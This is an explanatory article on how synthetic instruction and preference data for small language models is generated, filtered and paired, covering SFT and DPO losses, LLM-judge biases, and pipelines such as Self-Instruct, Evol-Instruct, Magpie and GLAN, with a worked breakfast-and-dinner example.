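# Generating and Curating Synthetic Instruction and Preference Data for Small Language Models

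## What instruction and preference data are and how small models learn from them

Synthetic instruction and preference data are training examples, written wholly or partly by one language model, that teach another language model to act as an assistant. Instruction data pairs a request with a response worth imitating. Preference data pairs a request with two responses and marks one as better. The model that writes or scores the examples is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. Developers of small language models rely heavily on such data because having people write and rank answers is slower and far more expensive.

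Here, a "small" model means one with up to about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. There is no agreed limit, and some definitions go up to 40 billion. Models of up to about 10 billion can run on a good laptop or, at the lower end, on a phone. The Gemma, Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families all have models in this range. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some exceed a trillion.

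The records are simple. The two below adapt an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's online course on training assistants.

| | Instruction record | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. |
| First response | Air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long red ones, an effect called Rayleigh scattering. | Chosen: Air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long red ones, an effect called Rayleigh scattering. |
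| Second response | None | Rejected: It is blue because light does things in the atmosphere and so on, which is just physics. |

Many records also carry a system message, which sets a persona or a constraint, and some run to several turns.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example "The capital of the United States is", which a base model continues until it reaches its length limit or produces an end marker. A base model continues a question in the same way, and the most likely continuation may be an answer or another question, as if the text were a quiz.

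A chat template is a short piece of code that turns a stored record into one string, with markers where each speaker's message begins and ends. The markers differ between model families, and Lambert warns that a small mismatch can break training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce the response. The loss on one record, the number that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

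where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *T* is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), *y<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th token and *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is everything in the response before that token. The term π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the token. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.693 to the loss and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so a record full of surprises moves the model much more than one it could already have written.

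The loss covers response tokens only, although the model still uses the prompt as context. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token response. If the loss included the whole record, about 95% of its terms would come from the prompt. A clumsy prompt in a dataset therefore does less direct harm than a bad response.

When a teacher model wrote the response, SFT is also a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another. Lambert shows in *Lecture 7* that lowering the SFT loss on a teacher's text pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. However, the student trains only on the teacher's text and must later continue its own. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the teacher score text that the student wrote.

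### Direct preference optimization

SFT has no means of marking a response as bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does have one. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers first train a reward model to give responses a numerical score and then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from its starting point. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

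$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model (normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT), β sets the penalty for straying from it, and *Z(x)* rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z(x)*. *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. However, the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and in that difference *Z(x)* cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs that needs no separate reward model. It is built from the log-ratio of a response, which measures how much more or less probable the response is under the student than under the reference:

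$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r)]\big)$$

The chosen response is *y<sub>c</sub>*, the rejected one is *y<sub>r</sub>*, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

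At the first step the student and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference) and the rejected one −1 (about 0.37 times). With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.554. The pair's weight in the next update also drops, from 0.5 to about 0.43, while pairs the model still orders wrongly get more weight. At β = 0.5 the same shift would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20, leaving less to gain from moving further, which is why a large β keeps the student close to the reference.

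The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, even though the chosen response is now less probable than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can be catastrophic. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows the chosen response's probability falling gradually in a real training run of a 1-billion-parameter model. Marking a response as chosen therefore does not guarantee that the student will produce it more often.

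It also matters which model wrote the two responses. In the original recipe, the reference model writes both, which makes the data on-policy. Developers often reuse public datasets of other models' responses instead, which makes the data off-policy. If the model that wrote those responses is not available as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the model that wrote them.

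### Why larger models write the data

A small base model is a poor source of its own training data because its unaided answers are what need improving. Larger models became reliable enough to write or check that data fairly recently. In his textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert dates the change to GPT-4 and describes earlier models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as too unreliable for either task. Strong models now supply better responses at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest problems.

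AI labels are also much cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs under $0.01. At those rates, 60,000 labelled pairs cost at least $60,000 from people and less than $600 from a model. But leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The noise in human labels is easy to find. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers compare 400 pairs of responses, and the two annotators whose work they kept agreed exactly on 66.5%. Collecting more labels averages out this noise but does not remove a bias that every label shares.

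Cheap generation has made datasets much larger. By the approximate figures in Lambert's course, Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. Lambert also teaches there that quality matters more than quantity, that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a single domain, and that about a million prompts are enough for a general assistant. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result, and it doesn't define "quality".

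### Three meanings of quality

Correctness is whether a response is true and does what the prompt asked. Style covers length, tone, layout and fluency. Usefulness is whether training on the record improves a particular student at a particular skill. In the blue-sky pair, the chosen response is both more accurate and better written, so a student trained on many such pairs may learn to favor either correctness or style.

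Style can be mistaken for correctness even when two answers have the same content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown, four of the five scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Two people who judged a sample of 30 pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. A filter built on one of those four models would rate formatted answers as higher quality because of their formatting.

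How useful a training record is depends on the student model as well as the record. A correct, well-written response that the student would have given anyway has an SFT loss near zero, so training on it barely changes the student. Usefulness also depends on the target skill, and therefore on the test used to measure it.

### How researchers measure chat ability

The most direct method is to ask people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Collecting votes takes time and money, so most experiments use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses.

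MT-Bench, from the same paper, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. The judge commonly scores each answer out of 10. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions. Its score is a win rate, which is the judge's average probability of preferring the model's answer to a baseline model's.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure overstates how reliable judges are, because some agreement happens by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that correcting for chance lowered agreement on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 85% raw agreement to a corrected score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of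 the 21 at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. How well a judge predicts human preferences is evidently a weak guide to how well it spots errors.

IFEval scores responses with a program instead of a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents its 541 prompts, which contain 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Strict accuracy checks the response as written. Loose accuracy also accepts a response that passes after the program removes markdown emphasis or the first or last line. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule. IFEval measures little beyond compliance with explicit constraints, since a wrong answer passes if it meets them.

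Which training data looks better can depend on the test. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), subsets selected for quality improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on IFEval. According to the paper, this is because following instructions depends more on coverage than on the quality of each example.

### Biases of LLM judges

The best-known problem with model judges is that they tend to favor longer answers. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. AlpacaEval was also easy to game with longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be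 detailed.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

$$P = \sigma\!\left(a_m - a_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The *a* terms are the overall strengths of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, *s* is its standard deviation, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ<sub>*x*</sub>, and for how each model performs at that difficulty (ψ). Setting Δ to zero and averaging over all 805 instructions estimates the win rate at equal length. With this adjustment, the swing narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with human feedback fell the most places in the ranking, so older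 claims about such models that rest on raw AlpacaEval scores deserve less weight.

Whether a study finds length bias in judges depends on how it measures it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik had judges compare answers with versions expanded to about 2.8 times the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, both also among Norman's 21, clearly favoured the longer version (+0.40 and +0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). Soumik's pairs isolate length better and are closer to the answers a judge compares when the teacher model is wordy.

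Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and to record a tie if the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues measured the largest order effect in the smallest judge they tested, Qwen 3 8B, which matters to anyone considering a cheap model for labelling data.

Self-preference is harder to establish, since a judge may rank its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent gold judgments. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) holds the answer fixed and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by seven others. On 620 questions from practising doctors, with authorship hidden, all eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus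 5, ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

Judges also favour answers from models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested four open model families from 2024 and found that each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Much of this effect was associated with familiarity, since accounting for how predictable the text was to the judge cut the estimated family effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of free text, and self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. This fits the familiarity explanation, because selections contain no prose for a judge to recognise.

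When a single model family writes the synthetic responses, labels the pairs and judges the trained student, the student's score may rise simply because its outputs have become more like the judge's. Mixed panels of judges reduce this risk, but their results depend on which judges are included. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

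## How models generate instructions and responses

A developer who wants 50,000 instruction records needs 50,000 different prompts and a good response to each. A model asked directly for that many tasks soon starts to repeat itself. Other common failures are prompts that are too easy, prompts that cover too few topics, and wrong responses. Each method below was first developed to address one or two of these four failures, and developers often combine several methods.

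### Growing a dataset from seed tasks

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, was both the teacher and the student. Each prompt listed eight instructions under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:", six written by humans and two taken from the model's earlier output. The list ended with an empty "Task 9:" for the model to continue, and generation stopped at "Task 16", so each call produced up to seven new instructions.

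The model then wrote an input and an output for each instruction, usually in that order. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because writing the input first skewed the inputs toward one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, the model mostly wrote grammatical sentences. Filters removed near-copies and tasks that a text model cannot do. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output pairs and cost about $600.

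Much of this data was wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 records and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and only 54% of the records were entirely valid. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on private user data and human labels. Wang and colleagues point out that most faulty records had the right format or were partly correct. Before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, so it could learn a good deal even from incorrect answers in the right format.

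Correct answers helped further. Yan describes a follow-up test in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* in which a stronger OpenAI model rewrote the outputs but left the instructions and inputs unchanged. GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on the rewritten outputs than on the originals.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the 175 seeds but changed the teacher to text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions. According to Stanford's notes on the code, it also generated 20 instructions per call, stopped treating classification tasks separately, and produced one example per instruction instead of two or three. This gave 52,000 records for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs. In a blind comparison on single-turn requests, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Alpaca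 also picked up the teacher's tendency to give short answers, and it seemed to invent facts more often than the teacher. In one example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

Generating prompts from seed examples solves the shortage of prompts, and a similarity limit keeps out near-copies. The new prompts still resemble the examples shown to the model in topic and difficulty. Neither pipeline tests whether an answer is true.

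### Making prompts harder or broader

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct to deal with prompts that are too easy. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, using one of six prompts picked at random for each instruction. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps or complicating the input with data or code. The sixth broadens the dataset by having the model write a new instruction in the same domain that is "even more rare" but about as long and difficult.

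The prompt for adding a constraint limits each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student generalise less well.

ChatGPT then answered the new instructions, and four rules removed failures:

- a rewrite that added no information, in ChatGPT's own judgement
- an answer of under 80 words that contained "sorry"
- an answer made up only of punctuation and very common words
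- a rewrite that copied phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting prompt

A failed instruction went back into the pool unchanged for another attempt. The final dataset had about 250,000 records, including the original 52,000. Rewriting 52,000 instructions four times produces 208,000 rewrites, so the rules can have rejected only about 5% of them.

To test the data, the WizardLM team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the records and compared it with Vicuna, a model trained on 70,000 conversations shared by real users. Human raters preferred WizardLM by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test set and by 3.8 on Vicuna's. The smaller figure is the safer estimate because the team built its own test set to include more hard instructions, the kind Evol-Instruct produces.

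The rules do not check correctness, and the teacher is more likely to make mistakes on harder questions. Rewritten instructions can also become too difficult for a small student to learn from. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compared Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters as rewriters. Students trained on the 8B model's rewrites did significantly better on IFEval, which tests explicit constraints. The paper also found that instructions that were overly complex and hard to understand lowered performance. A larger teacher is therefore not always the better choice for writing prompts, even if it is better at answering them.

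The rewriting rules also depend on the subject. Requiring lower memory use makes a coding task harder but is irrelevant to a conversation about travel. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the hand-written rules with a prompt that has the model list ways to complicate the instruction, plan the rewrite, carry it out and review the result for unreasonable parts.

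### Adding explanations to responses

The outputs in Self-Instruct averaged 19 words, which is enough for a label or a short fact but not for the reasoning behind it. Microsoft's Orca (2023) added that reasoning. According to Yan, its developers took tasks from FLAN-v2, a large collection of existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, and attached system messages such as "think step-by-step", "justify your response" and "explain like I'm five". GPT-3.5 wrote 5 million responses and GPT-4 wrote 1 million. The student model had 13 billion parameters, slightly above the usual range for a small model.

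Orca 2 varied the style of explanation by task. Its 817,000 GPT-4 responses used strategies such as answering step by step or recalling relevant facts before answering. The student models had 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Explanations give the student model many more tokens to learn from per prompt. They don't widen the range of prompts, which depends entirely on the source collection. They also don't guarantee correctness, because a teacher model can fluently explain a wrong answer.

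### Writing instructions for existing text

The methods so far take a prompt and generate a response. Instruction backtranslation works the other way round. It treats a passage of human writing as the response and generates an instruction that the passage would answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it predicted the instruction from the response.
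2. They ran this model on 502,000 passages from web pages, each the text under a heading, to get a candidate instruction for every passage.
3. A second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, rated each candidate pair on a five-point scale.
4. They trained a new model on the best pairs plus the original 3,200, used it to rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the new selection.

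The strictest cut-off, 4.5 out of 5, kept 41,821 pairs, or about 8%. The student improved steadily as the set of selected pairs grew, but adding more unfiltered web pairs did not help. GPT-4 was the judge, and such judges often favour longer responses, but length is unlikely to explain the difference because the unfiltered responses were slightly longer than the selected ones.

The same study compared datasets made in different ways by fitting a curve to the results:

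$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

Here *w* is the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on *N* records, and *C* is a constant. Every doubling of the data adds the same amount to the win rate, and α determines that amount.

| Dataset | How its makers produced it | α |
|---|---|---|
| Selected web pairs | Instruction backtranslation | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | Evol-Instruct | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Alpaca's prompts, answers by GPT-4 | 5.40 |
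| Open Assistant | Human writers | 4.43 |
| Alpaca | Growth from seed tasks | 1.99 |

Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 provide the most controlled comparison because they use the same prompts. Each doubling of the data improved results 2.7 times as much with Alpaca-GPT4's better answers as with Alpaca's. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4's bias toward its own style, since GPT-4 both generated the answers and scored the results. That bias cannot explain the top result, which came from data with no GPT-4 text.

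In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) scaled the idea up to more than a billion pairs, enough to train a model from scratch. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, forums and search engines instead of having a model invent the instructions, then turned the queries into about 18 million templates with slots for specific details. A question about replacing eggs in pancakes, for example, would become a template with slots for an ingredient and a dish. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, matched each document to six templates. A 3-billion-parameter model then filled the slots and assembled an answer from the document.

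At least 80% of each answer had to be text copied from the document. To save computation, the model wrote only the first and last words of a long quotation, and ordinary code filled in the rest. A small judge model scored each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that scored 4 or more stayed in the dataset. With equal numbers of training tokens, pretraining on these pairs beat pretraining on the original documents on three benchmarks of response quality.

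Human-written source text widens the range of topics and reduces the risk of invented facts. But errors in the source text remain, and web pages are rarely written as replies. Li, Yu and colleagues handled the difference in style by giving the web pairs and the human-written pairs different system messages.

### Sampling prompts from a chat model

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no seeds, documents or instructions to the teacher. It gave Llama 3 chat models only the part of the chat template that opens the user's message, and the models continued it with a plausible user request. *Magpie* then fed each request back in the normal way to get a response.

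Repeating this produced 4 million pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 3 million of them in 206 GPU hours, or about 14,600 pairs per GPU hour. On chat benchmarks, a Llama 3 8B base model trained only on Magpie data did better than models trained on earlier public datasets, including some that were also trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval, it also beat Meta's chat version of the model, for which Meta had used more than 10 million training examples.

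Because Magpie uses no seeds, its prompts range more widely. In a map of topics, its data covered the same areas as Alpaca, UltraChat and an Evol-Instruct dataset. But the teacher's training determines the mix of requests, and more than half were for information. A system message can steer the teacher towards maths, code or another language. Near-duplicate prompts also had to be removed, and the answers in the raw pairs are unchecked. The quality ratings in the paper came from Llama 3 8B, which had written most of the data. The method also requires direct access to the template, which in practice means a model with downloadable weights.

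### Personas and topic trees

Developers can also vary the prompts a teacher writes by including a short description of a person in each request. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, extracted a billion such descriptions from web data. The public release, Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), has 200,000 of them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the example of combining "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks" with "create a math problem".

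For example, the coding prompt in *Tulu 3* (2024) asks the teacher model to take on a given persona and write a Python question to post on Stack Overflow. The question must suit a beginner or intermediate programmer, specify the input and output, and contain no solution. A second prompt then asks for only the solution.

Personas add less variety than you would expect from their number. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-based prompts with two human-written sets. One measure was how much a file shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text shrinks more. The human-written prompts shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona-based ones by 2.84 and 3.20. The persona-based prompts were also less varied on the other four measures.

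They then had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts in the role of 100 personas. Detailed personas, such as a PR manager with expertise in press releases for influencers, gave hardly more variety than short ones such as "a PR manager". For DeepSeek-V3, the compression factor was 2.36 with no persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. Setting a word limit without a persona lowered it to 2.29. These measures capture wording better than content, so they may understate how much personas widen the range of subjects. Templates can also cause repetition. Every question from Tulu 3's coding template must begin with "Question: Write a python function to".

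A topic tree sets out in advance what the data should cover. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, modelled theirs on a school system and called the method GLAN. GPT-4 proposed fields of knowledge, and human annotators voted on which to keep, leaving 126 disciplines. GPT-4 then listed 100 to 200 subjects for each discipline and wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session. The pipeline built each homework question from one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts. One session with five concepts allows 31 selections, and a pair of such sessions adds 575 that draw on both. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, producing 10 million question-answer pairs.

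Training on this data raised Mistral 7B's score from 43.4 to 80.8 on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, and from 28.0 to 48.8 on a coding test. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose only from 62.3 to 62.9. The data covered 126 disciplines, but it evidently improved problem-solving much more than knowledge. On GSM8K, the student also beat GPT-3.5, which scored 74.1, even though GPT-3.5 had written the training answers and the pipeline did not check them.

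*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's current tool for this kind of planning. The tool randomly samples each record's topic, difficulty, persona and output format before a model generates any text. Developers can then compare the finished dataset with the intended mix. Developers can also build a topic list from the student model's errors.

### Checks during generation

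All these methods produce some bad records, so developers test records as they go. The checks differ in what they can detect.

Filtering by format rules takes the least compute. These rules remove prompts and answers that are very long or very short, outputs that repeat the input, and requests that mention images. For structured outputs such as JSON, a parser can confirm that the format is valid but not that the values are correct.

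Similarity limits deal with repetition. Wang and colleagues added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. In its usual form, for texts *a* and *b*, it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the numbers of words and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A rewording can slip past this limit easily. One of the 175 seeds, which Yan reproduces, begins "Is there anything I can eat for a breakfast that doesn't include eggs" and also asks for protein and a total of 700 to 1,000 calories. The question "What high-protein, egg-free breakfast comes to about 850 calories?" asks for nearly the same thing, but it shares only "breakfast" and "calories" with the seed and scores 0.13.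 Magpie compares embeddings instead, which can detect similar meaning in different words.

Running generated code tests whether it works. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model wrote programming puzzles with solutions, and an interpreter filtered out the pairs that failed. This works best when the puzzle itself defines what counts as a correct solution. A database query can run without errors and still answer a different question from the user's. For text-to-SQL data, where the task is to turn a request into a database query, Greco and colleagues therefore combined syntax checks with five LLM judges. They kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidates.

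Answer checking requires a known correct answer. STaR, another system in the survey by Liu and colleagues, generates reasoning for questions and discards any that ends in a wrong answer, but it keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one. In *PersonaMath* (2024), the teacher first solves the original maths problems, and only those it solves correctly are then rewritten with personas. If a rewrite changes the numbers, the original answer no longer applies.

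When the correct answer isn't known, a developer can sample several answers and keep the most common one. If a question has one tempting wrong answer and the teacher is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right 68% of the time. If the teacher is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the teacher usually gets right and hurts on the others. A program must also be able to compare the answers, which is easier when the prompt fixes the format of the solution's last line, as the maths prompt in *Tulu 3* does.

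Developers can use rejection sampling with a reward model for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. The teacher writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses brings quickly diminishing returns. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 responses lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 lies 1.77 above it, but sampling 16 takes four times as much compute. Picking the top score favours responses that the reward model overrates. Xu and colleagues also subtracted the score of a base model's response to the same prompt from each response's score. A difference near zero suggests that the base model would learn little from the record.

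Each of these checks can distort the mix of prompts, because hard ones fail more often. If half the candidates are easy and half are hard, and 50% of the easy ones pass but only 10% of the hard ones do, 83% of the accepted data is easy. So a strict filter for wrong answers can bring back the problem of easy prompts. Greco and colleagues recommend measuring the mix again after filtering, then changing the seeds or sampling to restore it.

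### One seed task through a whole pipeline

The breakfast question above can serve as a worked example. The pipeline generates new instructions from seeds, applies one Evol-Instruct rewrite and samples several responses. Only the seed is real; the other texts are illustrations.

| Step | Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Is there anything I can eat for a lunch that doesn't include meat, yet includes protein, and has roughly 500-700 calories? | Discard | 18 of its 21 words match the seed in order, a ROUGE-L of 0.86 |
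| New instruction | Draw a picture of a high-protein breakfast. | Discard | Contains "picture" |
| New instruction | Suggest a vegetarian dinner that has at least 30 grams of protein. | Keep | ROUGE-L of 0.18 with the seed |
| Rewrite | Rewritten prompt: suggest a vegetarian dinner that has plenty of protein. | Discard | Copies a phrase from the rewriting prompt |
| Rewrite | Suggest a vegetarian dinner that has at least 30 grams of protein, using only ingredients that keep for a week without a refrigerator. | Keep | Adds one constraint in 11 words |
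| Response | Sorry, I can't give dietary advice. | Discard | Short and contains "sorry" |
| Response | Lentil curry: a cup of cooked lentils (18 g of protein) and a cup of cooked rice (4 g), 30 g in total. | Discard | The figures add up to 22 g |
| Response | Lentil curry with paneer: a cup of cooked lentils (18 g) and 100 g of paneer (18 g), 36 g in total. | Discard, if the judge notices | Paneer, a fresh cheese, needs a refrigerator |
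| Response | Lentil and chickpea stew: a cup of cooked lentils (18 g) and a cup of cooked chickpeas (15 g), 33 g in total. | Keep | The sum is right and dried pulses keep |

The paneer answer is the hardest to catch. It passes the format rules and the arithmetic check, so rejecting it depends on a judge or reward model recognizing that paneer needs refrigeration. It can still serve as the rejected response in a preference pair, because it is plausible but has one clear fault. The accepted answer is only partly verified. The arithmetic check doesn't verify the protein figure for each ingredient, so an answer that wrongly listed lentils at 25 grams a cup would pass as long as the total matched.

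## How preference pairs are generated

Developers produce preference pairs in five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, often from an existing instruction dataset.
2. Obtain at least two responses to each prompt.
3. Rank the responses, using a judge or something already known about them, such as which model wrote each one.
4. Form pairs from the ranking.
5. Discard doubtful pairs, such as ties.

The methods differ mainly in where the responses come from and how developers rank them. With all of them, DPO can learn any difference that recurs across the pairs, even an unintended one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. If a judge slightly favours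 longer answers, training on its labels could lengthen the model's answers in the same way.

### Turning scores into pairs

Suppose a judge scores four responses to the request for a vegetarian dinner that has at least 30 grams of protein and uses only ingredients that keep for a week without a refrigerator. The invented scores below run from 1 to 5.

| Response | Follows instructions | Truthful | Honest | Helpful | Mean |
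|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil and chickpea stew, 33 g | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lentil curry with paneer, 36 g (paneer needs a refrigerator) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Lentil curry with rice, "30 g" (really 22 g) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Refusal to give dietary advice | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

Three common rules turn these scores into different training data.

| Rule | Chosen over rejected | Score gap |
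|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Stew over refusal | 2.5 |
| Best against random | Stew over paneer, rice or refusal, each with a one-in-three chance | 0.5, 2.0 or 2.5 |
| Every pair at least 1 point apart | Stew over rice, stew over refusal, paneer over rice, paneer over refusal | 2.0, 2.5, 1.5, 2.0 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the most reliable label, but training on that pair mostly teaches the student model to answer instead of refusing. Only the pair of stew and paneer responses isolates the storage condition, and pairing the best response with a random one produces that pair a third of the time.

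The minimum gap removes that pair. It also removes the pair of the rice curry and the refusal, whose order is debatable because a confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer. The paneer dinner, which breaks the prompt's condition, is the chosen response in two of the four remaining pairs.

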